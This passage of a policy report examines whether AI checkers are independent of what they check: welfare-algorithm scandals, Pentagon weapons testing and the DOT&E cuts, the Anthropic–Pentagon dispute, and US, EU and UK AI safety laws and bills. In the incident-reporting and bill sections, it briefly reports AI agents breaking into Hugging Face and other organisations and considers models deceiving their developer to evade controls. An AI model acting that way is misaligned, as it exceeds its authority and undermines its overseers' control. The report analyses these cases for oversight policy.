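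The people harmed were also expected to prove the system wrong, with far less information than the institution had. Welfare recipients had to find old payslips, and branch managers could not see Fujitsu's records of known faults. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise.

The Australian Ombudsman, the Dutch administrative court and the English criminal courts were all outside the institutions involved, but they missed early opportunities to stop the harm, at least partly because they accepted the institutions' accounts. The bodies that succeeded could demand documents or force the government to defend its position in public. Like the nuclear and drilling disasters, these cases are famous failures, so we cannot tell from them how often internal warnings work.

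The reforms have mostly dealt with compensation and disclosure. Australia refunded the debts, replaced its appeals tribunal in 2024 and agreed in 2025 to pay victims another A$475 million. The royal commission also recommended that agencies have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman, and that a body monitor automated decisions. The Netherlands opened a public register of government algorithms and assigned its data protection authority to coordinate their supervision. Britain's parliament overturned the Horizon convictions by law in 2024, and the government began to review the legal presumption that computers work correctly in 2025.

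M-25-21 would probably not have covered Robodebt or Horizon, because it excludes software that follows only rules written by people. Even if it had covered Robodebt, the required checks might have missed the problem, because the averaging worked as its designers intended and OMB does not require a legal opinion in impact assessments. The Dutch model is closer to what OMB had in mind, since it learned from data and was used to look for benefit fraud. But the tax authority could have said that the model only selected which applications staff would examine, much as DHS says that officers check ELITE's addresses.

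## How do armed forces check their own AI?

M-25-21 does not apply to national security systems, so the US military uses its own procedure to decide whether an AI-enabled weapon works and is lawful. Some of the people who check the weapon are well separated from those who build and buy it. But they all work for the Department of Defense, whose secretary, Pete Hegseth, wants it to adopt AI much faster.

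### From prototype to battlefield

Suppose the Army wants a drone that can find and attack enemy vehicles without an operator choosing each target. The programme office buying the drone runs the first tests, called developmental testing, with the contractor to check whether it meets its technical specifications. The programme manager wants to find faults early, while they are cheap to fix, but also has to keep to a schedule and a budget.

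In operational testing, soldiers use the drone in realistic conditions against people playing the enemy. Each service has its own agency for this, separate from the programme offices. For major programmes, the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) must also approve the test plan and report on the results.

Military lawyers review the weapon under the law of war. They consider, for example, whether soldiers can direct it at military targets and whether it would cause needless suffering. More than 170 states must carry out such reviews under Article 36 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never joined that treaty, but its own policy requires similar reviews. If a weapon has learned from data, the lawyers cannot tell from its design alone what it will attack, so they depend heavily on the testers. A software update can also make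 a review out of date. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, treat rapid change in battlefield technology as a familiar lesson of the war in Ukraine.

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials under Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons.

| Stage | Who does it | To whom they answer | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developmental testing | The programme office and the contractor | The service's acquisition chief | Nothing beyond their own programme |
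| Operational testing | The service's test agency, with DOT&E overseeing major programmes | The service's leaders; for DOT&E, the Secretary | Full production of a major weapon, but only until DOT&E has reported |
| Legal review | The service's lawyers | The service's top military lawyer | A weapon they find unlawful |
| Senior review | Three top officials, at each of two points | The Secretary and Deputy Secretary | Development or fielding, unless the Deputy Secretary waives the review |

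In February 2025 Hegseth removed the top military lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he did not want them to be roadblocks to the president's orders. There is no public evidence that this changed any weapons review, but it showed the remaining lawyers that giving an unwelcome opinion could be risky.

### Directive 3000.09

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, despite some news reports that it does. The Defense Department issued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012 and last rewrote it in January 2023. The directive does not require a "human in the loop", according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. Its main principle is that people must exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force,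 a phrase that has lacked a clear definition, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

The Congressional Research Service describes two rounds of senior review. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve a weapon before formal development begins. A second round of approval is required before the military fields it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. These officials are powerful enough to stop almost any programme, but each round includes someone with a reason to want the weapon, because the research under secretary's main job is to develop technology and the acquisition under secretary's is to buy weapons.

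Many weapons never reach this review. DefenseScoop (2023) lists exemptions for several defensive systems, such as operator-supervised systems that intercept sudden attacks on a base. The Deputy Secretary can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". In 2019 the Pentagon said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Breaking Defense suggested that either no programme had been both autonomous and lethal enough to qualify, or any such programme had received a waiver. In 2023 a spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the department would not discuss the review of any particular weapon. Congress has since addressed waivers in a section of its 2026 defence act, which AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061* summarises under the title "Notification of waivers".

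Another gap concerns software that finds targets and recommends them to an officer. Because the officer gives the order to fire, the software may not count as an autonomous weapon, even if the officer almost always accepts its recommendations. DHS makes much the same argument about ELITE, its address-finding tool. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system, which would require changing the directive's definitions. At a Washington hearing in September 2026, critics warned that AI might select targets faster than people could check them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

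President Trump ordered an update of the directive in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days to finish the update and required a review every year after that. An annual review suits a technology that changes this quickly, but it also gives the department a yearly chance to loosen rules it wrote for itself. The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that this places accountability in the chain of command rather than with external regulators.

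### The Pentagon's independent tester

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 because it did not trust the services to judge their own weapons. The president appoints the director, subject to Senate confirmation, and can dismiss the director but must give Congress the reasons. The director reports directly to the Secretary of Defense and also sends Congress a yearly report. If the Secretary ignores the director's findings, the director can still report them to Congress, which controls the department's budget.

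James Burton, an Air Force colonel in another Pentagon office, had no such protection when he clashed with the Army soon afterwards over how to test the Bradley, an armoured vehicle that carries infantry. He wanted to fire real anti-tank weapons at Bradleys loaded with fuel and ammunition. The Army preferred a gradual series of tests and argued that engineers learn little from a burnt-out wreck. By Burton's account, the Army also made the vehicle look safer than it was, for instance by filling fuel tanks with water. In 1984 Burton's superiors ordered him to move to Alaska, but dropped the order when members of Congress protested.

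The Army eventually ran more realistic tests and improved the Bradley's protection. In 1986, the year Burton retired, Congress required such tests for major weapons, and it later had DOT&E oversee them. The Army had a reasonable argument about test methods, but outsiders had little reason to trust its choice because it was also defending the vehicle and deciding where its critic would work.

DOT&E has limited power over production. A major weapon cannot go into full production until DOT&E has reported on its operational tests, but the Pentagon can buy many units before then. When it approved full production of the F-35 fighter in March 2024, the manufacturer had already delivered nearly 1,000. The office's influence comes mostly from reporting its findings to Congress.

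### The cuts of May 2025

On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader (Military Times, 2025). The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, calculates that this cut the staff by more than half. It says Hegseth also ended the office's authority to hire contractors, who had filled gaps in its expertise. He put Carroll Quade, a Navy testing official, in charge temporarily.

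Hegseth's memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save more than $300 million a year, according to MeriTalk. Every service already has an operational test agency, so the claim of redundancy has some basis. But Congress created DOT&E because those agencies belong to the services whose weapons they test. GAO had also found in 2015 that the office's oversight caused few serious disputes and only limited delays.

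Two Democrats in Congress, Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross, called the cuts "dangerous" and said they put oversight of about $74.5 billion at risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025). The yearly saving is about 0.4% of that sum, so a few undetected faults in expensive weapons could cost more than the cuts save.

A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but left the office less able to do its job. The office oversaw 173 programmes in 2025. Staff told GAO that they now had more programmes than before, programmes outside their expertise, or both. When work stopped on a support contract, they had trouble getting test data for about two months. They had also lost some of the secure rooms for work on classified programmes.

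GAO did not identify a weapon that reached troops with a fault the old office would have caught. Its evidence is about the office's capacity, and part of it comes from staff with an interest in their office's size. Still, the finding is plausible, and the department seems to want further savings. Arms Control Today reports that the department's latest budget request cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The law protected DOT&E's existence and its right to report, but not the money and skilled staff it needs to produce useful reports.

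The loss matters more for AI than for tanks. AI-enabled and autonomous systems can change with every software update, so testers may need to retest them many times. In December 2024 the department issued a manual on the operational testing of such systems, which falls within DOT&E's field. Many drones are too cheap to count as major programmes, because the legal definition depends largely on cost. DOT&E can add smaller programmes to its list, but it needs people to oversee them. Staff also told GAO they feared the services might use a faster purchasing route, the "middle tier", to avoid some tests.

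### The AI strategy of January 2026

In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy that treated slow adoption as a greater danger than imperfectly aligned AI. It redefined "responsible AI", previously the name of a programme of ethical principles and testing tools, to mean mostly models without ideological tuning or supplier restrictions on lawful military use. Staff can still test for reliability under this definition, but an official who objects to a risky yet lawful use has less policy to cite.

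In early 2025, before the strategy appeared, the department moved to close the offices that worked on preventing civilian harm, although a 2022 law requires it to keep a centre for civilian protection. As with DOT&E, the law made the centre much harder to abolish than to shrink.

The department is building a command for autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the project's leaders answer directly to Hegseth and want the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. They are asking Congress for powers to buy equipment as well as use it. Their memo suggests that, if Congress does not pass a law, Hegseth could delegate powers he already has. The project's leaders would then have the same direct access to Hegseth as DOT&E's director, but they would be working on his priority, while the director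 would have a reduced staff.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

With internal checks weaker, a supplier might try to limit how the military uses its AI. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the appeals court's account of the dispute. Anthropic relaxed its terms for national security work but still prohibited using its model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and it refused.

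On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk. The government usually applies this label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). On 6 March the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The Pentagon argues that it should be able to use a tool it has bought for any lawful purpose, and that a supplier's restrictions could endanger an operation. Anthropic answered that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

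No American law bans autonomous weapons, and the department can revise Directive 3000.09 by itself, so "any lawful use" is not a firm limit on them. Anthropic's contract set a limit on autonomy that the Pentagon could not change alone. But Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes a lack of agreement about what "autonomous weapons" means, so the two sides could have accepted the same wording and still disagreed about whether it covered a particular drone. An unelected company would also have been deciding which lawful operations its customer could carry out.

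Courts have ruled differently because Hegseth used two different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views. She also blocked a government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order that barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

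On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse predicted on 20 November that the court would probably rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

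Even if Anthropic won completely, it would not be much of a check on the military, because it could withhold only its own model and the Pentagon could buy someone else's. The White House's June memorandum makes replacement easier by directing agencies to bring in models from several suppliers. Agencies must also ensure that no company can disable a system troops depend on, or substantially change it without the government's approval. They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

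A supplier would also make a poor inspector, because it may see little of what the military does with its model on classified networks. Anthropic's refusal was more useful as a public warning. By June, Directive 3000.09, a relatively obscure document, had become central to a fierce debate in Washington, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The dispute over Anthropic's refusal was probably one reason, and the use of AI in actual operations was another. But few companies will want to give the same warning after seeing what it cost Anthropic, which says it has lost billions of dollars in business.

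### What outsiders can see

Nobody outside the government can test a classified weapon, whereas researchers can test a commercial model on the day a company releases it. Secrecy is often justified, since an enemy who knew how a drone recognises a tank could learn to fool the drone. But classification can also hide an embarrassing test result, and outsiders can't tell which reason applies.

Congress sees the most because its defence committees can read classified reports, control the budget and ask the Government Accountability Office to investigate. The public sees less. Since its report for 2021, the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E) has also produced a restricted edition with details that the public one omits. Congress still depends on the Pentagon for much of its information, so a smaller DOT&E leaves Congress less informed too.

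The US Defense Department's inspector general can investigate from inside, but the Secretary can block an investigation to protect national security and must then explain the decision to Congress. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the department's inspector general and those of many other agencies.

Courts are the weakest check on how the military uses force. In 1998 American missiles destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan, and its owner sued, saying the government had wrongly linked the factory to terrorism. In 2010 the appeals court in Washington refused to decide whether the attack had been a mistake, because it considered this a political question. Anthropic could sue because the government had punished an American company, but a family abroad whose house an AI system mistook for a military target would probably have no such case.

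### Britain's procedure

Britain has joined the 1977 treaty, so Article 36 binds it. The Ministry of Defence published a description of its weapons reviews in 2016. Military lawyers from all three services carry them out at a centre that writes doctrine and does not buy weapons. They give written advice at several points in a purchase, so the ministry can change a programme before most of the money is spent. This separates the lawyers from the buyers better than leaving reviews to the service that wants the weapon. But the lawyers still work for the ministry, which does not normally publish their reviews.

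Britain separated safety from operations after a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the Ministry of Defence, and another company, QinetiQ, had reviewed it as an independent adviser. In 2009 an inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger. The people involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and they treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise.

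The ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority the next year to regulate military flying, including drones. The authority is part of the ministry but separate from the people who buy and fly the aircraft. It checks whether an aircraft is safe to fly, but leaves lawyers and commanders to decide whether its targets are lawful. An autonomous drone could therefore meet the authority's safety standards and still attack the wrong vehicle.

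## What separation do laws and bills now require?

The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. For civilian AI, laws in Europe and the United States require more checking than they did two years ago, but the developer still does most of it. The table begins with the rules that leave the most checking to the developer.

| Rule | Who writes the safety requirements? | Who checks before launch? | Status in December 2026 |
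|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The company, within broad promises | The company and the auditors it hires | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | The company | The company | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | The company | The company | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | The company, within the code's terms | The company, usually with outside evaluators | Voluntary way to comply with a law in force |
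| EU high-risk systems, most listed uses | The EU | The maker | Postponed to December 2027 |
| EU high-risk systems, some biometrics and regulated products | The EU | An outside body or a public authority | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |

### California and New York

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They can change the framework at any time if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

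*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes this as a way to collect evidence while the technology is changing too fast for detailed rules. Companies have most of the expertise, so the state lets them design their own safeguards and then checks their claims. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls compulsory transparency the right starting point. Since *Trust but Verify* was finished, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives reports under SB 53, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves suggest that experts on these laws are as scarce as experts on testing models.

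The "verify" half is weaker. SB 53 requires no outside audit. A large developer only has to explain how it uses outside assessors and, when it launches a model, how far they were involved. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

SB 53 covers models that a company keeps for itself. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

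California's definition of an incident is narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured, and nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in might still have counted if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, but only if the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happened outside a test designed to provoke it. Ziosi and colleagues want California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The EU's code of practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, seems more likely to cover a case like this.

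A company also can't report what it has not noticed. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, point out that Anthropic found its models' break-ins at other organisations only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its records. An outside auditor with access to those records might have helped in the months before that search, but a wider definition would not have.

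New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, largely copies California's approach and does not require outside audits either. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, sets fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations, and creates an AI oversight office inside the state's financial regulator. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute.

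A new California bill, the Assure Act, would put outside auditors inside the largest AI developers and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*).

### Who can safely report a problem?

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the authority to investigate it. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

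If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This rule could help in disputes like the one over OpenAI's October dismissals, because a judge could make the company produce its evidence.

But the list of protected recipients does not include outside evaluators. The Act protects a researcher who tells the attorney general about a skipped test, but not one who tells METR. SB 53 might give little help to the two researchers who said OpenAI objected to their contact with outside safety organisations. Adding accredited evaluators to the list would be a small change, although companies would want some protection for trade secrets.

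The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York depend on the state's general employment law. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and it applies to workers generally, not only those with safety jobs.

### General-purpose models in Europe

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks. They can sign the code of practice to show that they comply. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that do not sign must still obey the law and show in another way that they comply.

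The code makes outside testing the default for these models. A developer can skip it if the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. A public call that stays open for 20 business days can count as a search. The second exception is reasonable while there are few evaluators, but a developer that offers unattractive terms might find no evaluator and still comply.

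The company chooses its evaluators, as it would under American law. But under EU law, if the Commission doubts the result, its AI Office can demand documents, test the model itself or appoint experts to do so. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $300 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, so it is too early to know how readily it will use them.

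### High-risk systems in Europe

The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems. Such systems include AI that helps choose job applicants, grade students, award welfare benefits, or assess people for the police and migration authorities. The EU sets the requirements for data quality, accuracy, records and human oversight, but most makers can certify their own compliance under Annex VI.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. It checks its own quality management system, compares its technical documents with the Act's requirements, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plans match those documents. It then signs a declaration, adds the CE mark and registers the system. Nobody outside the company has to examine the software before the first customer uses it. National authorities can inspect it later and order the company to withdraw it.

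The EU says it made this choice because outside certifiers had little experience with such systems when it wrote the law. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to more of the listed uses. Until then, makers check their own systems against rules set by others. This is stricter than SB 53 in that the maker cannot rewrite the requirements, but looser in that no outside tester needs to take part.

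A maker can also decide that its system is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow preparatory task. The maker must document that decision and cannot use this exception for a system that profiles people. American agencies have used similar discretion to reclassify their own systems.

Outside assessment is compulsory in two main areas. One is AI that works as a safety component of a product that already needs an outside check, such as a medical device. The other is biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance or try to recognise emotions, if the maker has not fully followed approved European standards. The assessor is usually a "notified body", a private organisation that a government has approved. It must be independent of the maker, but the maker chooses and pays it, much as factories in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors.

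For biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public supervisor does this assessment instead. EU countries must give the supervision of AI in policing and migration to their data protection authority or to a body with comparable independence. This separates the roles better than in the US Department of Homeland Security, where the department's own officials approve its systems. But police software that doesn't use biometrics can still go through self-assessment, and a supervisor would later have to investigate biometric systems it had itself approved.

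None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU had planned to introduce most of them in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The technical standards that makers were supposed to follow were running late.

### The White House Accord

No federal law in the United States requires developers to have their models tested. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets the government vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Developers can choose whether to take part (Newsday, 2026).

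The White House did not publish its framework for evaluating AI models. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that only companies that might take part would learn the details. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to release it. Some secrecy about the tests makes sense, because a developer could train a model to pass them. But if the standard for passing is also secret, outsiders can't tell whether the government applies it equally to every company.

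On 29 September, after the summer's break-ins, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's preferred name for AI). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, with internal and external audits and scrutiny by the company's board. This resembles the three lines of defence plus an external auditor. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump also planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety.

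The accord creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That was a fair description in September, but the government has since put some pressure on the companies. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Missing the deadline would break a promise but no law, and the companies choose their own auditors.

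The government may also have more power than the word "voluntary" suggests. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, reports that the Commerce Department used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities. Hashim and colleagues think the administration in effect already requires approval before a release. If they are right, developers have a strong reason to cooperate, just as nuclear operators did when they knew the regulator might step in. But an export law is poorly suited to this, because it was not designed for judging whether a model is safe and gives the public no standard for judging the decision.

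### Three federal bills

Members of Congress have made three major proposals that would replace these informal arrangements. As of early December 2026, none is law.

| Question | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads it? | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| How far has it got? | Revised bill | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |
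| Who evaluates the models? | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Who employs the evaluators? | The verification organisations | The verification organisations | The federal government |
| Who can block a model? | The government | The government, whose approval every release needs | The Commerce Secretary |

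All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let states keep stronger laws. Letting states keep those laws is a major change from the first FRONTIER Act, which Trahan wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte in July. According to the LessWrong post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the July version would have overridden state law in three areas. It would also have required a yearly independent audit of any developer with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Obernolte has not formally backed the revision.

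The choice between private and government evaluators depends partly on how many developers there are to evaluate. Freedman and Hadfield expect licensed verifiers to grow into a profession outside the AI companies, which insurers could also rely on to price the risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that there are only about five leading developers, so government testers could be faster and more independent than an industry that would have to start from nothing. With so few companies, the case for government testers looks stronger, as long as the government can pay enough to recruit them. Private verifiers would also need someone other than the developer to assign and pay them.

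The effect of a slow evaluation also depends on whether a model needs approval before release. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposed framework in which the federal testing centre had to evaluate each model but could not block it, and the developer could launch if the centre missed its deadline. An understaffed centre would therefore not prevent a launch. Under the MONITOR Act, a release needs approval, so delay would hurt the developer. That gives developers a reason to provide evidence quickly, but a slow or politically motivated regulator could hold back a safe model for months.

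The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and before they released them. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, which would narrow the gap between a developer's losses and society's. The regulator could also limit how fast a company increased its models' abilities and require meaningful human oversight of AI research.

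Even this might not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test. Evaluators already working in the building might have questioned the decision to restart the tests, but only if they could see those tests and had someone to call. The bill's emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately, while most of its other measures would not start for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider the bill the strongest of the three but call this delay its biggest problem.

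Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other outside groups pressed for the same division of labour in September, asking Senate leaders to have the government set safety standards and to make independent audits compulsory. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs said, "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn’t be the exception."

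Developers are also trying to shape the law. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. Lawmakers have good reason to listen to companies, which know which rules are workable. But a company that helps write the law gains some of the advantage of one that writes its own safety framework.

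### Are the public checkers separate?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the US government. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement agency. CAISI cannot demand access to a model or stop its release, so it relies on agreements with companies. *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (Washington Examiner, 2026) describes its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Congress allowed CAISI up to about $10 million for 2026, a small sum given what investigating a single incident can cost.

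The Great American AI Act, a draft bill from June, would have given CAISI more money and authority. The Institute for Law & AI says it would have authorised $100 million a year, moved CAISI out of the measurement agency, and put it in charge of a system of independent audits. But the Commerce Secretary would have appointed CAISI's director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The bill would therefore not have made CAISI more independent of the department's political leadership.

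Britain's AI Security Institute has much more money, about £66 million a year, but no more legal power. It too relies on companies to let it test their models. Its parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, wants those companies to invest in Britain. In July 2025 the department signed an agreement with OpenAI that covered both possible investment in AI infrastructure and research with the institute. There is no public evidence that the agreement softened any test result, but an informed outsider could reasonably wonder whether it might. That is enough to fail GAO's test of independence in appearance.

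There are good arguments for leaving the testers where they are. A developer may show more to a scientific institute than to a regulator that could punish it, and both institutes have found faults that developers then fixed. The Commerce Department already employs measurement experts and runs the export controls that it used against Anthropic's models. A new agency would have to compete for staff with AI companies that pay far more. In the United States, even an independent commission might not stay independent for long, because the courts have become less willing to protect such bodies from the president.

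All three bills would put the regulator in the Commerce Department. The argument against this is that the department exists largely to help American business, and it runs a programme to promote exports of American AI. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary the power to block a model, so the Secretary would have to weigh a safety warning against the success of an industry that the department promotes. The Atomic Energy Commission's leaders faced a more severe conflict of this kind, because they also ran their own reactor programme.

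The placement probably does less harm while the institutes only test and advise, particularly if they publish their findings. It becomes more serious once the same department can approve or block a release. Congress could leave the testers in Commerce and give the final decision on releases to someone else, or require the Secretary to publish the testers' advice before overruling it. The second option would be much easier to pass and would copy the rule that made the Atomic Energy Commission publish its safety advisers' reports.

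Moving the job to another part of government may not solve the problem. The Super Intelligence Force, which set the deadline for hiring auditors, answers to the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). The intelligence agencies he oversees have their own uses for powerful AI, including models that are good at hacking. The AI Office in Brussels has legal powers that the American and British institutes lack, but it is part of a Commission department that also promotes Europe's AI industry. California and New York made a simpler choice, sending incident reports to an emergency services office and a financial regulator, respectively, neither of which is responsible for growing the AI industry.
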